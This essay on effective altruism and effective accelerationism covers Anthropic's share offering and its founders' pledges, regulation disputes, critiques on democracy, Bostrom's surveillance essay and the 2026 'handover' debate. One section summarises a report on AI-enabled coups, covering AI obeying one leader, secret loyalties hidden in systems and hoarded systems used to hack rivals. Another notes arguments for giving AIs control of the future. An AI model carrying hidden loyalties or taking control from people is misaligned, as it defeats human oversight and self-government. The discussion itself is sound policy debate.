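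The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei both now distance themselves from effective altruism. Dario said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist, though "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and Daniela said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." FTX had made the label embarrassing, and by September 2026 it was politically dangerous too. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by one of President Trump's political advisers that used the siblings' connections to present them as part of a fringe movement.

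Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", which goes too far for a company with more than 5,000 employees and public shareholders. But its founders came out of the movement and kept its fear of AI and its habit of comparing charities. Critics who count the founders' fortunes as evidence about effective altruism should also count their promises to give the money away.

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, offering 980 million at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only 2.4% of these, so most of the money went to the company, and very few people had yet turned their shares into cash. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

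The founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to charity. The company has put a further 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of the employees take part in a donation scheme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. At the offering price, using the estimates that Canelakes reports, the commitments have these approximate values:

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | What could still change |
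|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion | The amount depends on what employees pledge |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders may change their minds |

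Excluding the founders' pledges, these commitments come to about $136 billion, 17 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to charity since 2014. Most of that money was still only promised in late November. In its filing with the US regulator, Anthropic described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of their intentions. Employees may put their gifts into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity but don't have to pay any out each year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

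Anthropic's founders will still be extremely rich if they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that together they hold about 1.69 billion shares. The fifth they would keep is worth $28 billion at the offering price, an average of $4 billion each. Someone who followed Singer's argument about the drowning child to its conclusion would give away most of that too.

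The founders will also keep much of their power. Under the plan in the filing, they together cast 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still have a say in how to cast those votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A person who cared more about power than luxury could therefore give generously and keep what he most wanted. Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", but giving shares away on these terms spreads the wealth much more than the control.

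The size of the gifts depends on how well Anthropic does. Each extra dollar on the share price adds about $1.6 billion to the $136 billion. Anthropic also says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value. Charities that hope for this money have a reason to want Anthropic to grow and to be careful about criticising it.

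Anthropic's managers defend the business with an argument like the one for earning to give, except that the good is done through influence instead of donations. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by proving that a careful developer can succeed commercially. On this view it has to make money, because competitors won't imitate a company that fails. The argument has the same weakness as the graduate's defence of her trading job, because if rivals would build dangerous AI anyway, Anthropic's founders can justify building almost anything a little more carefully.

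Many campaigners for AI safety have stopped accepting this. On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, signed and published a statement against the company, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". The next day, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. The timing suggests that these campaigners were not mainly after money, since Anthropic was the source of the largest charitable windfall their field had ever expected.

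### Profit in place of charity

Effective accelerationists have less to explain than effective altruists, because they don't think making money needs to be justified. In their theory, a profit means a company has made something people value at more than it cost to make, so a founder who grows rich this way has already done good, whatever he does with the money. Verdon goes further and dismisses charity as a waste.

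Altruists have good reason to take economic growth and investment seriously. Economic growth in China lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, far more than any charity has. Invested money also compounds. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $29,000 in fifty years, and the companies it finances may make useful things in the meantime.

But someone who invests the $1,000 can still donate the $29,000, so compounding affects only when to give. The example of China also gives little support to a San Francisco investor's case, because another AI start-up may do little for people without electricity. And a child who survives malaria grows up, works and has ideas, so the effects of charity compound too.

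Andreessen supports the argument with Nordhaus's 2% estimate, which he reports correctly. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 working paper, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices. Prices fall because competitors copy the new idea, and the inventor's advantage disappears within a few years.

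Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is too narrow for Andreessen's argument. It counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, leaving out the normal return that investors also receive. It is also an average over half a century, and the share is low because of competition. A founder who keeps competitors out will capture a larger share, so his fortune is a worse guide to how much he has done for others.

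Above all, Nordhaus's estimate concerns profits that people have already made. If an invention brings its owner $1 billion and everyone else $49 billion, the public keeps its $49 billion whether the owner spends his share on a yacht, another company or vaccines. To show that reinvesting is better than giving, Andreessen would need to know what the next billion will achieve, which Nordhaus did not estimate.

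Even an investment that reliably returns 50 to 1 might do less good than a gift to the poor, because an extra dollar helps a poor person more. Suppose an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. Then a dollar does as much good for someone living on $700 a year as $100 does for someone on $70,000. A dollar invested to bring $50 of benefits to people on $70,000 would do half as much good as a dollar given to the poorer person, ignoring the cost of delivering the gift. The comparison depends on the investment, and would change if the new technology also reached the poor, as mobile phones did.

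### What Andreessen and Verdon own

Andreessen would profit from faster AI. His firm led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI seven months before he published the manifesto, and it led an investment in the French AI developer Mistral two months after. It has also held shares in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money and usually takes about a fifth of the profit. If a $1 billion fund grew to $3 billion, the partners would receive roughly $400 million. Rules that delayed AI products or made them more expensive could greatly reduce that profit.

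White thinks Andreessen's writing follows his financial interests, and in Citation Needed she read his 2011 and 2020 essays the same way as the manifesto. The same record also allows a kinder interpretation. Andreessen was celebrating software long before the current AI companies existed, and an investor who believes in a technology will naturally put money into it. We can't tell from the timing of his investments whether the belief or the interest came first.

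Verdon's financial interests are smaller and more closely tied to his ideas. His company, Extropic, designs chips that use the random motion of electrons to do some of the calculations AI needs, and hopes to use much less energy this way. It raised about $14 million in December 2023, just as Forbes was making him famous. He bases both his philosophy and his product on the physics of heat and disorder, so each helps to advertise the other. But developing untested chips is a risky way to get rich, and someone who only wanted money could have found easier work in AI that year.

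Effective accelerationism relies on wealthy supporters such as Andreessen and Tan mainly for an audience. Unlike effective altruism, it has no large grant-making foundation and few staff to pay. An anonymous engineer who puts "e/acc" beside his name earns nothing for it, though he may own shares in his employer and hope that they rise.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Accelerationists, in turn, accuse people who want AI regulated of self-interest. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023, Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. In parts of the United States, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was sinful. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed every legal competitor for a day. Yandle argued that a regulation is most likely to pass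 when it has both kinds of supporter.

Andreessen thinks campaigners who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and the heads of large AI companies are the bootleggers. He says these executives want the government to license only a few developers, which would protect their companies from start-ups and from free, openly published models. He adds that anyone paid to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. That description covers many of the staff whose salaries Coefficient Giving funds.

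Large companies can welcome a costly safety law because it burdens their smaller competitors more. Suppose that complying with the law costs every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, would hardly be affected, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million would have to close.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, and some of the rules that safety campaigners want would fall hardest on the leading companies. A ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, which the protesters outside Anthropic demanded, would cost that company far more than a start-up. Yandle's story also includes bar owners, who wanted to open on Sundays and had money at stake too. An investor in start-ups who campaigns against regulation is in the same position. The story doesn't settle whether the law was good, since Sunday closing might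 have reduced drunkenness even while it enriched the bootleggers.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 raised a similar suspicion. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, seeking to represent paying customers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and so gave subscribers less for their money.

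Each company spends enormous sums to keep up with the others, so such an agreement could let them all save money without losing customers. But the same competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, even if everyone involved sincerely wants to. Employees of several laboratories had complained of this pressure in a joint statement in July. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask Congress for an exemption, and object only to a private agreement.

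Amodei had asked the government for something close to that exemption, a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Publishing an essay about it would be unusual for companies forming a secret cartel. Altman's reply helps the plaintiffs more, because he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work on common safety standards. The court will have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

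The two sides of the suit don't match the two movements. Its defendants include Musk and Altman, whom few people would call effective altruists, and its lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, is not an accelerationist. Rowley warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between companies control its safety. President Trump asked why executives would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump and Andreessen can't both be right about the same rule, because the leading companies wouldn't support a rule to protect their profits if it would ruin them.

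### What each movement asks of the rich

Effective altruists ask their members to give money away, usually by pledging a tenth of their income, though Singer's original argument implies much more for anyone with a fortune. Accelerationists ask the rich to build and invest, though an accelerationist may also be generous. In 2012 Andreessen and his partners promised at least half of their income from venture capital to charity, but he didn't ask readers to do the same in his 2023 manifesto.

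Bankman-Fried's penthouse counts against him partly because he had said he was making money for other people. White mocks Andreessen for buying three mansions in Malibu, but the purchases break no rule that he accepts. Her criticism that effective accelerationism is comfortable for the rich is stronger, because a billionaire can follow it completely without giving anything up.

A billionaire who follows effective altruism completely must give away most of his wealth. Some will break a promise to do so, and others will keep control of a company while giving away its shares, but outsiders can compare what each promised with what he gave. Outsiders can begin making this comparison at Anthropic in the spring of 2027, when many employees will first be free to give away most of their shares.

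## Democracy and effective altruism

Someone who calls a movement anti-democratic may mean any of four things:

- that its members reject democracy as a form of government, like a man who wants a chief executive to run the country and no elections to remove him
- that they prefer rule by experts, like a woman who would let a panel of economists set every tax and forbid parliament to overrule it
- that they use private wealth to settle public questions, like a billionaire who offers a poor city $100 million for its schools if it runs them his way
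- that they oppose public regulation, like a factory owner who campaigns to repeal the limits on what he may pour into a river

Some of these charges are more serious than others. The factory owner may strongly support elections, and asking his representatives to repeal a law is a normal part of democracy.

The charge of opposing regulation fits effective altruists worst. Those who fear AI ask governments to inspect, license or even ban the most advanced systems, and those who work on farm animals campaign for laws against cages. They appeal to elected governments, and voters who dislike the resulting laws can elect politicians who will repeal them.

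Ordinary members also show little sign of rejecting democracy. In the Effective Altruism Survey of 2022, respondents placed themselves overwhelmingly on the left and centre-left, which makes them unlikely to support the Dark Enlightenment. But a question about left and right doesn't measure trust in voters, and the survey gives a student's answer the same weight as that of someone who directs millions of dollars.

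The charges about experts and money are harder to dismiss. Effective altruists rank causes using research that few voters have seen, and a handful of rich donors pay for much of what the movement does. Philosophers were criticising both practices before e/acc had a name.

### Philanthropy as private power

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation is a form of power and deserves scrutiny whatever good it does. Voters can't remove its trustees, and customers can't put it out of business. Taxpayers also help pay for it. If an American in the highest tax bracket deducts a $1 million gift, the government loses up to about $350,000 that elected politicians could have spent.

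Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, thinks the problem would remain without the tax break. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) she argued that even a useful gift can damage relations between equals. The donor may gain influence over a question that citizens should decide together, or may treat the recipients as people who can't judge what is good for them. Effective altruists usually defend a gift by showing that it worked, which doesn't answer this objection.

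Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, applies similar ideas to the movement itself. He starts from the view, shared by many development scholars, that severe poverty persists mainly because of bad institutions. Malaria nets and deworming pills leave those institutions in place. They may also weaken them, because a government feels less pressure to build a health service when foreigners provide the medicine. GiveWell had considered this danger for its top-rated net charity, but admitted to having "little sense of how important a concern this is".

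Lechterman's next premise is that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, whereas many people think it is enough that nobody does interfere. On Lechterman's view, a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Someone who relies on a foreign donor for protection from malaria is in a much milder version of the slave's position, because the donor chooses what to provide and can stop at any time. GiveWell revises its recommendations every year, and a charity that falls off the list may have to abandon people who relied on it. Effective altruists also fund only projects that meet their own standards of value, so their wealth lets them set priorities for communities too poor to bargain.

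Many critics conclude that effective altruists should work for political reform instead. Lechterman warns that this can repeat the same wrong. From the late 1990s, several large American foundations, including those of the Gates and Walton families, spent heavily to bring competition and performance targets into public schools. Surveys found ordinary people much less keen on market-style reforms than the wealthy, but opponents had far less money to make themselves heard. Lechterman compares this to shouting down an opponent at a town meeting, since neither wealth nor a loud voice makes a person's opinion any better. The unfairness is greater when the donor lives abroad and won't be affected by the reform.

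Lechterman also doubts that the movement's methods suit politics. Singer's example of successful advocacy was an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers, with an estimated return of 580% in one year. Lechterman replies that Oxfam could win because it had spent decades building a reputation and local partnerships, and that donors who demanded a return on every campaign would never have paid for this work. The gain could also disappear in the next budget.

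The claim about domination is the weakest part of this argument. A mother who receives a net has an option she didn't have before. If the donor stops, she is back where she started, unless her government has given up fighting malaria in the meantime. Lechterman offers little evidence that donated nets lead governments to do that. He also cites interviews with 60,000 poor people in 50 countries, many of whom complained more of powerlessness and humiliation than of physical want. He infers that many people would accept a shorter life to escape some forms of domination. But people who resent a local official's arbitrary orders can still want the net.

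Lechterman's warning about advocacy is stronger, and it applies especially to AI, where donors pay for research and campaigns on laws that would bind everyone. The Philosopher finds that effective altruists treat power as "mostly a benign tool", which may explain why they worry so little about holding it. They can reply that AI companies have far more money to spend on the other side. Lechterman does allow donors to use their wealth to offset another powerful group's undue influence, as a state might enter a foreign civil war only to cancel out another state's intervention.

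He suggests two other remedies. Donors could pay for poor people to organise and campaign for themselves. Or they could treat an aid programme as a trial and hand it to the local authorities if the people it serves approve. The second idea comes from Reich, who thinks foundations are legitimate when they test programmes and then seek public approval for them.

Effective altruists can also point out that many of those they try to help have no vote in the countries with the most money and power. Malawian children can't vote in American elections, and caged hens and people who will be born in 2200 can't vote anywhere, so a democratic government can neglect all of them with its voters' full approval.

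For foreigners this is only a partial answer, because many of them elect governments that a donor could consult. Hens and future people can't be consulted. A donor has the best reason to act for them because nobody else will, but they can never tell the donor that he has misjudged their needs.

### Crary on movements for justice

According to the philosopher Alice Crary (2024), effective altruists mostly neglect the justice movements already trying to change unjust institutions, or dismiss them as "ineffective", although effective altruists' methods can't support that verdict. A trial can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that didn't, but a long campaign for civil rights can't be tested that way. Crary argues that by favouring what they can measure, effective altruists ignore the political causes of misery and so allow more of it.

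Her earlier essay *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) describes what this did to campaigners for animals. Groups that rate charities act as "king-makers", raising the standing of organisations they consider effective, while others lose some of their funding. Some organisations change their missions to score better. Campaigners who object often keep quiet because they fear offending donors who admire effective altruism. The less favoured groups can still legally operate, but the ratings donors use help determine which of them survive. This is a small example of private wealth settling a public question.

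Crary gives good reasons not to dismiss a movement just because its effects are hard to measure, but those reasons don't show that supporting it does more good than buying malaria nets. Some movements for justice fail, and a few make things worse.

In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) defends effective altruists with a new version of Singer's drowning child. Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the townspeople are organising to build a fence around it. Your help won't affect whether they finish the fence, but as a lifeguard you could save several children. Freiman thinks you should obviously be a lifeguard, and that an ordinary person's contribution to political change usually makes as little difference as your help with the fence. Critics object that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would build the fence. He answers that we would starve if everyone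 became a neurosurgeon, but that this is no reason not to become one.

The example depends on Freiman's assumption that your help at the fence makes no difference. Suppose the fence would save 500 children in later years, and there is a 2% chance that the builders are one person short. Joining them would then save ten children on average, probably more than you could save as a lifeguard. Freiman can accept this, because he agrees that effective altruists should pursue reform whenever it does the most good. Lechterman thinks reform often does. His example is China, where agricultural reforms have received much of the credit for the fall in poverty, so even a slim chance of achieving something similar could do as much good as a great many bed nets.

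Freiman's defence works much better for someone with one vote and a modest salary than for a billionaire, who may be able to pay for the whole fence. But Reich and Saunders-Hastings worry about the power of a donor who can decide the outcome alone.

### Who defines existential risk

Two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, made the best-known charge of rule by experts. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism, and it defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, whether through extinction or something else. By that definition, it might count as a catastrophe if humanity lived contentedly on Earth for a million years but never achieved anything more.

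Cremer and Kemp also argue that most people don't share these values, although the researchers who hold them speak about the fate of humanity as a whole. In the 2024 reprint, they call the approach "languorously undemocratic" because it suits elites who are adding to the danger. They had also found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, though not all of that concerned existential risk.

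How existential risk is defined affects policy. Someone who wants only to prevent extinction and someone who wants humanity to fulfil its potential would both support deflecting an asteroid. But the first might welcome a permanent ban on AGI as a safeguard, while the second might regard the ban itself as a catastrophe. If a small group of researchers chooses the definition, it partly settles that dispute before voters hear of it.

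In their abstract, Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which kinds of society are best. They also want a more varied field and more democratic policy recommendations, but they don't propose putting the chance of extinction to a vote. This is sensible, because voters have a right to a say in what sort of future their governments pursue, even though they have no special insight into the path of an asteroid.

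A longtermist might answer that the field looks unrepresentative because few other people wanted to work in it. Other moral views dominate nearly every other area of public life, and everyone may gain if each group works on what it cares about most. This is a good defence of people who write papers, but it is less convincing once governments take the field's advice on risks that everybody shares.

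Experts who expect the best argument to win may also neglect politics. *Effective altruism in a non-ideal world*, a sympathetic essay on the movement's discussion site, warns that people steeped in moral philosophy may try to persuade everyone on the merits instead of working out how to make progress in the "messy and imperfect world of democratic politics". People who make this mistake are trying to influence voters rather than overrule them.

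Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that she and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over the paper, including whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. Their fear doesn't prove that any funder would have punished them, and Cremer published her complaint on the movement's own site. But Crary reports the same fear among animal campaigners. When critics depend on donors for money, the donors may never learn how many people disagree with them.

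### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which Bostrom published in *Global Policy* in 2019, is the hardest text for effective altruists to defend. Bostrom is a major influence on longtermists, and the Oxford institute he directed had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy by the end of 2021.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, the world would now have to stop 8,000 people.

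According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. He calls this condition semi-anarchic because states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to somebody. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

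Bostrom considers four kinds of protection: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global government. He expects only limited help from the first two. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that computers monitor for signs of a dangerous plot. He chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government might misuse the system.

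Bostrom concludes that the possibility of black balls gives people a reason to favour much stronger surveillance and global government, and that this reason grows with the probability of the hypothesis. He also says that either could have terrible results, including a despotism that nobody could overthrow. He gives no final verdict on whether the benefits would outweigh these risks, and critics are wrong to say that he recommends putting cameras on everyone's necks.

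But calling the essay a mere thought experiment understates how seriously he takes the idea of building a surveillance system in advance so that a government could switch it on in an emergency. He also warns that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it.

An elected government could in principle run the system, so the essay doesn't reject democracy as a form of government. But democracy would struggle to survive under it, because journalists need to meet sources in private and opposition parties need to plan without the government listening. Almost any emergency power can also seem reasonable if the imagined disaster is bad enough.

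### Preventing an AI-enabled coup

From 2025, researchers close to effective altruism worked on the danger that a few people might use AI to take power. That April, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report for Forethought on "AI-enabled coups". People who seize a country have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems could remove that obstacle by doing the work of those soldiers and officials.

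The report describes three ways AI might enable a coup. The head of a government or company could deploy AI that obeys him personally. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in its systems that would remain after the army bought them. Or one group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and to break into its rivals' computers. The researchers recommend training AI to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems so they can restrain one another.

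80,000 Hours has since advised people to work on the problem of extreme concentrations of power. MacAskill also listed it as a neglected area in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an October 2025 post that urged the movement to look beyond traditional AI safety.

This work is strong evidence against the charge that the movement rejects democracy. It is stronger evidence than the survey because it shows what people in the movement spend their time on, and because the possible coup leaders it considers include the heads of AI companies. It is a weaker answer to Reich or to Cremer and Kemp, since stopping a coup protects a country's existing elections but doesn't give the public more influence over the donors and researchers who chose the problem.

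### The dispute over "handover"

In the autumn of 2026, people in AI began to argue over whether humanity should one day let superintelligent machines run its affairs. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in an October lecture at Harvard. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thought people shared this belief because it seemed inevitable, whether or not they liked it. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own opinion and not OpenAI's.

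Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described the same outlook among people she had met in San Francisco. In a "handover", humanity survives but entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. She found it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one. Her main example was the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who had written that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned.

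The argument turned to Anthropic on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions, who said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", and who imagined in a 2024 essay an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people.

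On the other side, the report quoted Amodei as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei also complained that rival executives repeated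 slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting and that Mills's article "speaks for itself".

Amodei and Axios could both be right, because he denied holding the view himself, while Axios's central claim was about some of his employees. His distinction adequately explains the February remark if he was thinking of cars and hospitals. It explains the 2024 essay less easily, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered that economy only as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. Castro reports that Amodei pointed to other essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

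Other observers disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He called the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already delegate some decisions to AI when they ask it to write software. Mowshowitz opposes handover, but thinks the only workable alternative for any AI company is not to build superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and said other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

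The dispute bears on effective altruism only indirectly. Some of Anthropic's founders have had ties to the movement, but Axios reported the views of unnamed employees of a large company, who may or may not be effective altruists. Ball, who works for a competitor, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was extremely common in "AI safety circles", which overlap with the movement. He also said that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

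Williams calls handoverism mainstream within effective altruism and, as evidence of its wider popularity, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favours it. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote, so her figure is better treated as an impression than a measurement.

People within the movement's debates also disagree about handing control to AIs. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett supports giving even unaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, and he criticises effective altruists for arbitrarily preferring human values to those of AIs. A piece in Forethought's newsletter argues that if humanity does hand over control, it should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics over ones that preserve today's moral beliefs forever. It adds that someone could accept this and still think any handover would be bad.

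Whether a handover would be anti-democratic depends on who agrees to it and whether they can change their minds. A parliament that lets an AI run the railways but can take back control has given up no more than when it hires an engineer. If nobody can ever dismiss the AI, self-government ends, even if every voter approved. A company that installed such a ruler without asking anyone would be rejecting democracy in the most serious of the four senses. Alexander's condition is that people first check the AI "to our own satisfaction", and its meaning depends heavily on whether "our" refers to an electorate or a laboratory.

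## Democracy and effective accelerationism

The four charges apply to effective accelerationists to different degrees. They openly oppose public regulation, and they distrust rule by experts more than almost anyone else does. Whether they would let private wealth settle public questions depends partly on which questions count as public. Critics who make the most serious charge, that accelerationists reject democracy itself, often point to the English philosopher Nick Land's influence on the movement.

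### Nick Land's case against democracy

Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he predicted with evident pleasure that capitalism and its machines would displace humanity. He later had a breakdown, left academia and moved to Shanghai. In 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a long online essay whose title became the name of an anti-democratic movement. Much of it explains the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, and the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe.

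Hoppe thinks a hereditary king has a reason not to ruin his country because he treats it as family property. An elected politician has the use of it for only a few years, so he has little reason to care what condition he leaves it in. Land adds that whatever a politician saves may pass to his opponents, who will spend it against him. He also thinks politicians win elections mostly by buying votes with public money, so thrifty ones lose and the state keeps growing. Land sees democracy as almost the opposite of civilisation, which he considers the habit of giving things up now for the sake of the future.

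Suppose a flood wall costs $1 billion today and will prevent $5 billion of damage in twenty years. Hoppe's reasoning implies that a king whose heirs will own the country should build it, but that a president with four years left has little reason to, because he would spend the money and get none of the credit. Elected governments do neglect such projects. But kings have also emptied their treasuries on wars, and a dictator who fears a coup may expect less time in power than a president. Political parties outlast their leaders, and many voters have children who will live behind the wall. Land would have to compare what democracies and other states actually invest to prove his point.

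Land presents Yarvin's alternative to democracy with approval. A state would become a company whose shareholders elect a board that hires and fires its managers. Residents would be customers with no part in politics, and those who disliked the service could move to another state. Land summarizes this as "No voice, free exit." Yarvin names Singapore and Dubai among the nearest existing examples.

The threat of losing residents can restrain a government, but it does little for people who are too poor or ill to move, or whom no other country will admit. A worse problem follows from Yarvin's own view that nobody can control a sovereign power and that constitutions bind it only as far as it allows. If so, nobody could make the company keep its borders open, and its customers could not vote out a chief executive who closed them.

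Land has not become a democrat since. Sobchak's October 2025 interview, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, quotes him saying "I like liberalism", but a person can value property, law and limited government and still think voters threaten them.

### What accelerationists took from him

The founders of e/acc had certainly read Land. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they look forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase Land had used in a talk in 1994, and in a note at the end they credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They acknowledge part of his influence in that note, though Mother Jones (2024) claimed that they had avoided admitting it, probably because of his toxic reputation. In August 2023 Land posted "I like e/acc".

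The founders left out Land's attack on democracy. They argue at length against top-down control but say nothing about voting. They come closest to Land in another note, about "network states", communities that would form online and govern themselves. They imagine many such states, with different systems of government, competing for members and money. As in Yarvin's scheme, people would influence governments by leaving them. But the founders expect several kinds of government to succeed, and don't say that any of these must do without elections. Competition for residents is compatible with democracy, as in Switzerland, where cantons compete for residents and hold votes on many issues.

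Land's influence on Andreessen is easier to see. Andreessen borrowed the term "techno-capital machine" from Land and named him among the 56 "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto. He has also called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to a New Yorker article reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). Andreessen invested in Yarvin's start-up and has called Yarvin a friend, though in 2025 he posted that people can read Yarvin without becoming monarchists.

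Andreessen offers the patron saints as a reading list, in place of endnotes. They include the socialist Bertrand Russell; Brad DeLong, an economist who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury; and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Nobody could agree with all of them, so Land's place on the list shows that Andreessen learned something from him and doesn't mind saying so. Listing him is still a form of praise, and critics can fairly ask why Andreessen honoured an enemy of democracy without mentioning any reservations.

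Land and Andreessen reach different conclusions about humanity, progress and democracy. Land said in 1994 that "Nothing human makes it out of the near future", while Andreessen says the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". The philosopher Vincent Lê, whose Aeon essay appears as QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026), thinks that accelerationists in Silicon Valley have misunderstood Land, who began with a philosophy of human extinction, not a plan for solving people's problems. Land told Sobchak that "The acceleration isn't progress", whereas for Andreessen progress is the whole point. Land wants people to escape from democracy, but Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "Technologically strong liberal democracies safeguard liberty and peace."

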